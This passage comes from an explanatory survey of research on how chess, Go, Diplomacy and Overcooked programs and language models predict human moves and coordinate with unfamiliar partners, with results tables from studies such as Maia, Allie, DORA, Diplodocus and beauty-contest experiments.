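| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
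| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Search slightly improved every forecast when it had a suitable anchor, but made every forecast worse when the anchor was weak. In chess, suitably anchored search helped most with the strongest players. Search may have lowered Maia's accuracy in the 2020 study partly because the search was too weakly anchored.

Search also made Maia a far better player. At some settings, Maia with search won more than 90% of its games against Maia without search and also predicted human moves more accurately. Playing strength and prediction can therefore improve together when the search starts from a good model of people. The same approach has worked in the board game Diplomacy.

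Without search, the version of Maia trained on games between players rated 1900 to 1999 is hundreds of points weaker than those players. Choosing a strong player's usual move most of the time isn't enough to play at their level, because one bad mistake can lose the game. The weakest versions, however, can play better than the people they learned from, because choosing the most likely move leaves out many of the mistakes that individual players make.

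Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap with Allie in 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. They tested it without search, with the same amount of search for every move, and with more search in positions where Allie predicted that a person would think longer. The two versions with search used the same average amount of computation.

| Program | Accuracy in predicting people | Estimated rating against players rated about 2500 |
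|---|---|---|
| Maia, no search | 51.6% | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 55.7% | 2136 |
| Allie, fixed search | 55.9% | 2318 |
| Allie, search matched to human thinking time | 55.9% | 2528 |

Allie without search predicted human moves about 4 percentage points more accurately than Maia but played no better against these opponents. The two versions of Allie that used search predicted moves equally well but differed by 210 rating points in playing strength. Matching the amount of search to human thinking time improved Allie's accuracy only for players rated 2300 and above.

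*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) separates forecasting from search more completely. Maia-3, the latest Maia, predicts the 16 moves a person is most likely to play, and Stockfish scores each one. A small network learns from human games when to change Maia-3's forecast based on those scores. Even players rated above 3000 chose one of the 16 candidates 99.7% of the time. In these players' fast games, Matilda raised prediction accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%.

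Matilda's log score was less than 1% better than Maia-3's for players rated 2500 to 2800. The improvement was 4% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 12% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 22% above 3000. To test whether Stockfish's scores caused the improvement, Carlson trained smaller versions of Matilda with and without them on the same data. The version without them barely improved on Maia-3. Stockfish's scores helped most when the move Maia-3 rated most likely had a tactical flaw and the player avoided that move.

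Data on such strong players is unreliable, because between 76% and 98% of it came from declared bots or accounts that Lichess flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson removed these accounts, but any remaining players who secretly used engines would still make Stockfish look more useful for predicting people than it is.

Results in Go suggest that cheating isn't the whole explanation. A similar method improved forecasts of professionals' moves by about 2% both in 2025 and in 2014–15, when players had no superhuman Go programs to consult, but it made almost no difference for strong amateurs. Looking ahead seems to help when the players have worked out the same continuations themselves. Forecasting most other players also requires predicting which problems they will miss.

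### One design trained for two goals

Maia-3, released in May 2026, uses a network design that also makes engines stronger. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) represents the board as 64 squares and lets the network learn how the relations between them change with the position. For example, two squares on the same diagonal are relevant to each other if a bishop can move between them.

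When trained on human games, this design matched 57.1% of moves on Allie's test positions. Allie reached 55.9% with search and more than four times as many parameters, and Maia-2 reached 52.0%. When trained on games that Leela played against itself, the same design made Leela over 100 rating points stronger than it was with an earlier network of similar size. For comparison, Stockfish had gained about 46 points between two major versions, over 14 months of development. The new Leela beat Stockfish to win a computer chess cup and won two other tournaments that Stockfish entered.

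Monroe and colleagues conclude that strong play and human-like play don't have to conflict. But the stronger engine and the better predictor are separate networks that learned from different games. BT4, the Leela network that Siu and Istead tested, has the same basic design and matched only about 41% of moves on Allie's benchmark. Most of the 16-point gap between it and Maia-3 probably comes from the difference in their training games. A better design can improve both play and prediction without either one helping the other, so even if newer programs do both better, that wouldn't show that strength improves prediction.

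### What a forecaster of weak players knows

Learning to predict people may also teach a program a lot about playing well. Allie learned only from human games, but its estimates of who would win matched actual results about as well as Stockfish's did. Predicting even weak players' moves takes some knowledge of chess. For example, a program has to detect an attack on a beginner's queen before it can judge how likely the beginner is to overlook it.

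*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines whether Maia-2, when set to the lowest rating, lacks the knowledge needed to find the best move or has it but doesn't use it. Its dataset contains over a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake at that setting and the best move at a higher one.

They used 172 concepts that a computer can check exactly, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. For each concept, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity whether the concept applies to a position. The probes were right about 96% of the time on average, and their accuracy hardly changed across the 11 rating settings. A probe trained at one setting also worked well at the others. Maia-2 therefore still represents these facts about the board when it predicts that a weak player will ignore them.

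A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so Jiao and colleagues also tested whether this information was enough to find the best move. They retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's internal activity into a choice of move. They did this separately for 71 of the concepts, using the best move as the correct answer. For the lowest rating band, the network then chose the best move in 82.8% of new positions, up from 14.4% before retraining.

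The output layer can only reweight the information it receives, so the rest of the network must already have contained most of what was needed to find those moves. Training the layer only on activity from the highest rating setting worked almost as well, raising the lowest band to 80.0%. An output layer trained for one concept usually did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts, so the retraining didn't simply make Maia-2 stronger overall.

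The researchers also amplified the internal features most closely associated with a concept, without retraining Maia-2. This raised the lowest band to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it to only 16.3%. In this program, at least, weak play understates what the network has learned, which matters to anyone who judges an AI system's abilities from its behaviour.

These results show that a program that predicts human moves well can contain a lot of knowledge about good moves. But the researchers chose positions in which Maia-2 already finds the best move at its higher settings. Its training also included games by strong players, and a program trained only on beginners' games might not contain the same knowledge. Maia-2 analyses the position before it takes the players' ratings into account, which makes it likely to keep basic facts about the board.

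The 172 concepts describe the current position, not plans several moves long. Tang and colleagues probed Maia-2 in 2024 and found that its internal activity reflected Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position more closely at higher rating settings. They found no such increase for simpler facts, such as whether a player could capture the queen. Maia-2 may therefore represent the basic facts at every setting but represent the overall quality of a position less clearly when it predicts weak players.

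Litman (2026) found that Maia-3's calculations also change with the rating setting (*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*). Litman disabled small parts of the network one at a time to see which affected a move's score. As the setting rose from 700 to 2500, the parts that affected the score tended to lie deeper in the network, where they can use more of the earlier calculations. The shift was largest for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once. It also occurred for bad moves that became less likely at higher settings, so it doesn't just reflect growing confidence in good moves.

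## Programs trained against themselves and then paired with people

A chess engine that wrongly predicts a person's next move usually wins anyway, but when two players have to cooperate, a wrong prediction can lose points for both. Cooperative games are therefore a much harder test of what a program learns about others by playing copies of itself.

### How self-play settles on a convention

In the station game described earlier, two players score 1 if they choose the same exit and 0 if they don't. Suppose a program starts out going north 51% of the time and learns by playing a copy of itself. The copy also goes north 51% of the time, so going north scores 0.51 on average and going south scores 0.49, and the program learns to go north slightly more often. The copy changes in the same way, which raises the average score for going north, and eventually both always go north. If the program had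 started at 49%, the same process would have led both to always go south.

Each outcome is a *convention*, a way of coordinating that works only because both players follow it. A program that has learned either convention earns the maximum score with a copy of itself, but a program that learned to go north scores 0 with one that learned to go south. Before training, the two would have averaged about 0.5. Neither program explicitly predicts its partner's move, but always going north is a best response only if the partner goes north at least half the time. If we treat a program's own choice as its forecast of its partner's, as researchers did with chess engines, training made that forecast always right for a copy and always wrong for the other program. Self-play also gives a program no information about which exit people prefer.

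Many games also have a safer option. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, use a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees one of the two animals and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points if Bob is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal for free by switching a light on or off, or she can pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. With a copy, signalling earns 10 and removing the wall only 5, so self-play favours signalling. But "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good conventions. If p is the chance that Bob uses the same one as Alice, and he always guesses, signalling earns an average of

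10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

which is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. With a stranger who is equally likely to use either convention, it earns nothing on average.

Researchers call this problem *zero-shot coordination*: cooperating with an independently developed partner without practice or prior communication.

### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use a small example to show why the problem is hard to see in competitive games. In a two-player zero-sum game, a program that plans for a perfect opponent picks a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. When the two players share a payoff, the program picks a move that earns 8 points if its partner replies well but only 1, the worst result in the game, if the partner makes a mistake.

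To test this, the researchers built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks sharing a kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points. For each of five kitchens, the researchers trained some programs by self-play and others in a small population of programs that played one another. They also collected about 16 games between people per kitchen and used half of them to train a model that imitates human play. Another program learned to cook with this model. The researchers used the other half to train a second human model, which stood in for a person during testing.

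The self-play programs did very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the stand-in for a human player, where they struggled to match even a program that simply imitated people. The stand-in's own mistakes don't fully explain the drop, because a program trained with the stand-in did much better. The program trained with the first human model came closer to that result than the self-play programs did.

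The differences were smaller with 60 real people, each of whom played with one type of program. The program trained with a human model beat both types of self-play program in three kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the other two. The researchers suspect that people learned to work around the self-play programs' habits, which the stand-in couldn't do. They left out 41 recordings that were broken or in which people didn't try to cooperate. With these included, the human-model program's lead over ordinary self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

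Carroll and colleagues also tested how well each program predicted people's moves. The self-play programs did poorly, while the human models did reasonably well. The self-play programs were so often confident and wrong that the researchers raised every probability below 0.001 to 0.001 when computing the log scores. This helped the self-play programs most, but they still did far worse than the human models.

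In two kitchens, the researchers also tried programs that plan ahead instead of learning by practice. A planner that assumed an ideal partner did well with a copy of itself but badly with the stand-in, largely because the stand-in moved more slowly than the planner assumed. Planning with an exact model of the stand-in largely solved this. But a roughly correct forecast can be of little use to a player who relies on it completely. When the planner used the first human model, which came from different games in the same kitchens, the two cooks often repeated the same moves until time ran out. These loops were hard to escape because the researchers, to save computation, had made both the planner and the human models choose without randomness.

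### Unfamiliar positions and incompatible conventions

Some of these failures may come from unfamiliar positions, a simpler cause than a wrong forecast. A self-play program trains only on positions that it and its copy produce, so a partner with slightly different timing can put it in a position where it has never learned what to do. To test this, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten programs separately in each of the original kitchens and paired them with one another in *OvercookedV2*. They then repeated the training with games that started from positions collected from such mixed pairs. Each program still trained only with its own copy, so separately trained programs couldn't develop shared conventions.

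| Kitchen | With a copy | With a stranger | With a stranger, after wider training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from unfamiliar positions and that the original game is a poor test of coordination. The table largely supports these conclusions. But wider training also raised the programs' scores with copies of themselves, so gaps of 71 and 44 points remained in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit.

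But another program is an easier partner than a person. In Cramped Room, separately trained programs worked together almost perfectly, yet the programs from the 2019 study got stuck there when a person left plates on several counters. The planners also failed when they misjudged how fast their partner would move. Those failures are hard to explain by unfamiliar positions, since the planners work out a new plan wherever they are.

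Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which only one cook can see which soup to make, so that conventions would matter. In the simplest of these, that cook can give up points to press a button that shows the other cook the recipe, or can use a private signal, such as putting an ingredient on a counter. Self-play programs averaged 154 points with a copy of themselves and −55 with a stranger. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points. Training on a wider range of positions raised the score with strangers only to −17, since it doesn't teach a program what a stranger means by putting an onion on the counter.

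### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The board game Diplomacy lets researchers compare competition and cooperation under nearly the same rules. Seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. All players write their orders at the same time. Each order tells a unit to hold, move or support another unit, which can belong to another player. In the "no-press" version players can't talk, so they can cooperate only through their orders.

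In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. DORA then played 26 games against top human players in a two-player version, France against Austria, where a win scores 100% and players who draw share the score. It averaged 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. But a program trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of its games against DORA.

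In the seven-player game, the researchers put one program among six copies of another, so a program equal to its opponents would average 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier program, had learned from human games.

| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

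Two versions of DORA from separate training runs each did very well among their own copies but badly among copies of the other. The researchers suggest that the runs settled on different conventions. For example, two players who want to attack a third have to agree on whose unit attacks and whose supports it, because an order to support an attack does nothing unless the other player makes exactly that attack.

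How far the players' interests align matters more than how many players there are. Self-play fails in *Overcooked*, which has only two players, because they share a goal. Yet it has produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, where players have little chance to help one another. In a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't matter which equilibrium self-play finds, because of the minimax theorem. With more players it does matter, even when the payoffs sum to zero, because two players can gain together at a third's expense. A program then needs to know how the others cooperate.

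In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) kept self-play but penalized the program for departing from a model of human play, as Jacob and colleagues had done for search. During training, the program treated each player as one of several types, some that stayed close to the human model and others that could depart further from it to score higher. In actual games, it mostly chose strong moves while still predicting that others would play like humans.

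Two versions of this program, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and the people didn't know which player was the program. The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Program | How it learned | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% | 1 |
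| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to a model of human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% | 32 |

With 50 games per program, the gaps between the top three are within the margin of error, but DORA was clearly behind. It played about as well as an average participant, so it lost its superhuman advantage. BRBot's result shows that a player can do well with a reasonable forecast and a good response to it. The researchers think BRBot fell short of Diplodocus because it learned to count on blunders that its human model makes more often than real people do.

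The researchers also tested how well each program predicted people, by checking how often its preferred orders matched theirs in about 630 games that the human model hadn't learned from. One program started as an imitation of human play and then trained by self-play without the penalty. Its accuracy fell as training went on, while Diplodocus-High became much stronger and stayed accurate. In chess, self-play brought Leela closer to human play, but Leela had started from random moves, so it had much less accuracy to lose than a program that already played like people.

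### Learning from many kinds of partner

Another approach is to train a program with a varied group of partners so that it can't rely on one convention. Researchers usually create a pool of self-play programs, then train a new program to cooperate with all of them. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out that every partner in such a pool is still trained to get the highest score. In one kitchen, onion soup was quicker to make than tomato soup, so every partner made onion soup. When someone started a tomato soup, the program trained with this pool added onions and ruined it. Yu and colleagues also gave the partners randomly chosen preferences, such as a preference for tomatoes. The resulting program scored higher with people, who also rated it more helpful.

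A program trained with varied partners can also learn about them without being told to. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained programs with a memory to cook with partners who differed in how quickly they prepared ingredients and served soup. The programs could assign their partners' jobs and were rewarded only for the soup. The researchers used linear probes, like those in the chess studies, to read the partner's speeds from a program's memory. The probes became more accurate as a game went on. They were less accurate for a program that had trained with a single partner, and least accurate for one that couldn't assign jobs. The programs learned most about their partners when the knowledge could raise their score, although they had to learn only two speeds, not a whole way of playing.

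Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested such a program's predictions of people's moves. Their program, CECP, trained with partners at different stages of learning in a wide range of computer-generated kitchens. It also learned to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does. When paired with 73 people in two kitchens not used in its training, CECP scored higher than five earlier programs. It also predicted more accurately than chance whether a person would move up, down, left or right, or stay put.

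This is the best evidence so far that a program without any human data can predict human partners, but beating chance is a weak test. The predictions were also more accurate for people who scored higher. The researchers suggest that skilled partners are easier to predict, but skilled people may instead play more like the programs CECP trained with. CECP was also explicitly trained to predict, so its forecasts aren't just a by-product of playing well.

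### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Unlike these programs, language models are trained on a great deal of text about people before they play. But Hayler and colleagues found that this often didn't help in Cat and Dog, even when models were instructed to do well with independently developed partners. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to mean a cat, but GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog and described that as the natural reading. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose the safe option of removing the wall, while several larger ones turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw.

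Greater ability and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Models also predicted their own copies poorly. When the instructions said that an identical model was playing the other role, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Instead, it turned the light on for both animals, which gave its partner no information.

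*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that copies of the same model, when told they are the same model, beat the equilibrium score in most types of two-player game, especially those that reward matching choices. Larger models weren't better at this, and most models scored below equilibrium in team games with three options.

More recent results look much better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), language models had two hours to write a program for each game, test it with a copy of itself and revise it. They were told to make it work with independently written partners. The table gives scores in three of the new *Overcooked* kitchens, first with a copy and then with a program from a separate run of the same method.

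| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A button can reveal the recipe | 154 / −55 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Cooks must form a convention as they play | 145 / −81 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Cooks show the recipe by what they cook | 195 / 40 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |

Programs written by different language models also worked well together. Memorised solutions probably don't explain this, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the test kitchens and the programs also did well in two newly designed ones. These results show that a program tested only against a copy of itself can still work with unfamiliar partners. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote several alternative partners to test whether its program could work with them.

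Chirra and colleagues also ran the same language models with a different goal, to score as highly as possible with a copy. The more capable models then wrote programs that scored higher with copies but lost more when paired with strangers. With the original goal, which told the models to consider other partners, the more capable models did better with strangers. The more capable models were better at whichever goal they had, so compatibility depended on that instruction and not on ability alone.

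The study also had no live human players. The closest it came was a test in *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 19.3 points out of 25 when paired with bots trained on records of human games. An earlier method that uses no human data scored 19.7 with the bots, and the bots scored 23.8 with copies of themselves. So the large improvement in *Overcooked* didn't carry over to the most human-like partners in the study.

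Another Hanabi bot follows written conventions that many human players use. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.9 points with this bot when the model had not read the conventions, and 20.3 when it had. The researchers then trained neural networks by self-play while pulling them towards the moves of convention-following programs, much as Diplodocus was pulled towards human play in training. These networks scored about 24 with copies of themselves, nearly 22 with the convention-following bot and at least 21 with the bots trained on human games.

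## Language models as players: depth of reasoning and misjudged opponents

A program does best in *Hanabi* when it shares its partner's conventions, whereas a player does best in the beauty contest by thinking one step further than the others. Overestimating opponents in the beauty contest can therefore hurt a player's result as much as underestimating them. Researchers have tested language models on this game and several like it, mostly to find out how deeply the models reason. The results change quickly from one generation of models to the next. The newest model in these experiments is GPT-5.1, from late 2025, and later ones such as GPT-6 Astra may do better.

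### Levels fitted to language models

Kader and Lee tested six models on three games that people had played in earlier experiments. Three were reasoning models: o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, both from 2024, and Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking, from 2025. The other three were the standard models GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model answered 100 times in separate conversations, to stand in for 100 participants.

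The first game was the beauty contest with 11 players. The second was the two-player guessing game described earlier, in which each player has their own multiplier and range of numbers. In the third, the *11–20 money request game*, two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. Someone who doesn't think about the other player asks for 20, a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18, and so on.

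Kader and Lee fitted both the level-k and the cognitive hierarchy model to the answers. The table gives τ, the average number of reasoning steps in the cognitive hierarchy model. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash have no score for the guessing game because they almost never found the best response, even when the researchers told them the other player's number.

| Player | Beauty contest, two thirds | Beauty contest, four thirds | Guessing game | 11–20 game |
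|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | – | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

The reasoning models reasoned more deeply than people in the two-thirds game and roughly matched them in the guessing game, where o1-preview scored highest. In the 11–20 game, people were far ahead of every model. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) reports that earlier models reasoned at a depth between level 0 and level 1 in the beauty contest, below the human results.

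These estimates are less exact than they look. The human figure of 0.00 in the two-thirds game comes from Nagel's data, but Camerer and colleagues estimated a τ of 1.1 from the same data. The 95% interval for Claude 4 Sonnet in that game runs from 0.00 to 4.23. In the 11–20 game, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking is at about the human level or above under the level-k model, but its τ is only 1.00 under the cognitive hierarchy model. Kader and Lee explain that its answers fell into separate clusters, which the cognitive hierarchy model can't fit well.

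### Why a higher level is not a better forecast

The fitted levels come from the models' choices alone, so a low pick may reflect a forecast or just a memory that the right answer is a low number. Even when a pick reflects a forecast, a higher level can mean a worse forecast. The cognitive hierarchy model implies an average pick of about 27 in a large group with GPT-4's τ of 2.39, and about 18 with o1-preview's τ of 4.42. The best number in Nagel's Bonn sessions was about 25, so GPT-4's typical answer would have come closer to winning there than o1-preview's. Against copies of itself, however, o1-preview's best pick would have been even lower, about 12.

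Kader and Lee acknowledge that deeper reasoning doesn't always help. They name the two-player beauty contest as an exception, and o1-preview played it almost exactly as a fully rational player would, with a τ of 7.09. But the lower number always wins in that game, so it doesn't test whether a player can predict its opponent.

In the 11–20 game, a researcher can infer very little about a player's beliefs from a single choice. In equilibrium, players ask for 20 with probability 5%, 19 with 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20%, and 16 and 15 with 25% each. Each of these requests then earns 20 on average. Asking for 17, for example, earns 17 plus a 15% chance of the extra 20. Someone who expects equilibrium play therefore has no reason to prefer one of the six amounts over another, and a researcher could assign that person any level from 0 to 5, depending on which one they choose.

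Kader and Lee also had each model play ten rounds of the beauty contest with copies of itself, and announced the average after each round. By the last round, every model except Gemini 1.5 Flash was close to equilibrium, and the reasoning models got there faster. As with Nagel's participants, the models' numbers can fall from round to round without their reasoning getting any deeper.

### Opponents described in words

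A better test of forecasting is whether a model changes its play when told who its opponents are. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) took 16 versions of the beauty contest from five earlier studies and described the original participants to five models from 2024 and 2025. Each model answered each version 50 times.

People adjust to such descriptions too. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* notes that Marina Agranov and co-authors found that participants picked lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates. All five models moved in the expected direction in all six comparisons the researchers checked. For instance, in a two-thirds game, GPT-4o picked 8.6 on average against people with high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test and 30.4 against people with low scores.

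Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models treat their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do, mainly because the models usually picked lower numbers than the original participants had. But the winning number is only a half or two thirds of the participants' average, and comparing the models' picks with that number gives a different result. The table covers the four 18-player versions for which the human average is known.

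| Opponents | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various subjects, one half | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students of various subjects, two thirds | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, two thirds | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audience, two thirds | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

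Of the 20 averages, 18 are below the human average, but only 11 are below the winning number. Llama 4 Maverick clearly overestimated its opponents. If its pick of 2.8 was a best response, it expected students to average about 4, but they averaged 36.7. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini mostly picked numbers that were too high, as if they had underestimated their opponents. Claude Sonnet 4 was within 3 of the winning number in three of the four games.

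The models also differed in how strongly they reacted to the opponents' expertise. The winning number was 6.9 lower for the conference audience than for the economics students. Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its pick by 5.2 and GPT-4o by 5.6, both close to the actual difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick lowered theirs by more than 15, so they seem to have treated expertise as a sign that everybody would play close to equilibrium.

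The models' explanations are consistent with this pattern. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the 4,000 answers by type of reasoning. In 61% of its answers, Llama 4 Maverick either gave the equilibrium as its reason or repeated the reasoning steps until it reached zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 29% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2%.

Larger Llama models picked lower numbers, which the researchers describe as getting smarter. In the two-thirds game against students of various subjects, the average pick was 53.0 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 34.1 for the 70-billion model and 17.7 for the 405-billion model. Each average was closer than the last to the winning number, 24.5, but the newer Llama 4 Maverick picked so low that it missed by more than the 70-billion model did.

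The picks are hard to read as forecasts because the instructions told the models that they belonged to the same group as their opponents and had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. A model could take this as a request to imitate a typical student instead of trying to beat one. GPT-4o mini mixed up the two tasks in one explanation from a two-player game, where it chose 22 because that seemed close to what the others would average, although the rules reward picking two thirds of the average. None of the 500 answers in the two-player games included an explanation that zero is the best choice whatever the opponent does.

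### The 11–20 game

In the 11–20 game, most models reasoned less deeply than people. For *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) gave the game to eight models between February and April 2024, in 1,000 separate sessions each. Most of the more advanced models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, nearly always asked for 19 or 20. The typical request among the 108 people in the original experiment was 17.

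This could reduce a model's earnings against people. Suppose 10% of people ask for 20, 10% for 19, 30% for 18, 30% for 17 and the rest for 16. Asking for 19 then earns an average of 19 + 0.1 · 20 = 21, asking for 18 earns 18 + 0.1 · 20 = 20, and asking for 17 earns 17 + 0.3 · 20 = 23. Going two steps deeper than 19 would therefore earn more, but going only one step deeper would earn less. In the beauty contest, by contrast, Llama 4 Maverick would have done better by reasoning fewer steps ahead. A model labelled "more strategic" could therefore forecast people's play better in one game and worse in the other.

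Some errors had nothing to do with forecasting. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes treated the bonus as going to the player who asked for one more than the other. GPT-3.5 often picked 12, 15 or 16, treating its pick as the highest amount it was sure to receive, although that amount is 20. Claude 3 Opus sometimes justified a high request as fair to the other player. GPT-4's stated reason for choosing 19 was to avoid losses, but it also chose 19 in a version of the game where asking for less carried a fixed cost, so that reason may not be what determined its choice.

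Gao and colleagues then tried to make the models answer more like people. Telling a model to think step by step usually didn't help. Switching the instructions from English to Chinese made GPT-4 reason less deeply. When the researchers gave the models three sample answers, the models mostly copied them. Access to the original article brought GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 closer to the human pattern, but their answers still differed significantly from it. Only GPT-4o matched it, after the researchers trained it further on the original participants' choices and reasons. GPT-4o could therefore learn one set of human answers, but this is little evidence of how it would predict people in another game. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on data from many psychology experiments, gave varied answers that didn't match people's.

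### Repeated games against programs

In a one-shot game, a model can rely only on its general expectations. In repeated games, it can also learn from what its opponent does, and models' results in these games have improved a great deal. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* cites a 2024 experiment in which GPT-3.5 played ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors no better than chance, while GPT-4 learned something about its opponents but still did worse than people.

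*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models from the next generation against two simple bots. One repeats its last throw after a win and, after a loss, switches to the throw that beats its last one. The other repeats its last throw after a loss and, after a win, switches to the throw that its last one beats.

The second bot is easy to beat. If a player wins with paper against rock, the bot throws rock again, so the player can keep winning by never changing. The models lost to this bot by 6.4 wins on average, while people beat it by 6.4. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost by 20.3, even though it beat the first bot by 7. A player throwing at random would break even on average, so DeepSeek-R1 must have been following patterns that helped the bot win. It may have expected a losing opponent to change its throw, as people often do.

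People's success against this bot isn't clear evidence of good forecasting either. Zheng and colleagues note that people tend to repeat a throw that has just won. That habit is the perfect strategy against this bot, even if the player hasn't noticed what the bot is doing.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, with 251 people and 2,099 runs of four models: DeepSeek, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They collected the models' choices between August and October 2025. In one of their two games, the *inspection game*, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Each person or model played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that learned from the employee's choices and factored in how its own choices would affect the employee's.

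In one version, the researchers asked three of the models to predict the employer's choice before making their own. This makes the experiment especially useful because it gives both a forecast and a payoff for the same decisions.

| Model | Average payoff without a forecast | Average payoff with a forecast | Accuracy of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
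| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |

All three models earned much more when they made a forecast first, but only GPT-4.1's forecasts were better than guessing. Gemini 2.0 Flash raised its payoff by more than half even though its predictions of the employer were less accurate than a coin toss.

The likely reason is that forecasting made the models less predictable. Without forecasting, DeepSeek worked in 1% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 5%, so an employer that learns would soon know what to expect. When they forecast, they worked in 40% and 47% of rounds and changed their choice far more often. The groups of models and people that switched more also earned more. A model can therefore play better by becoming harder to predict, without getting better at predicting its opponent.

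GPT-5, which already reasons before answering, averaged 26.6 without being asked for a forecast. This was not significantly different from the human average of about 27.

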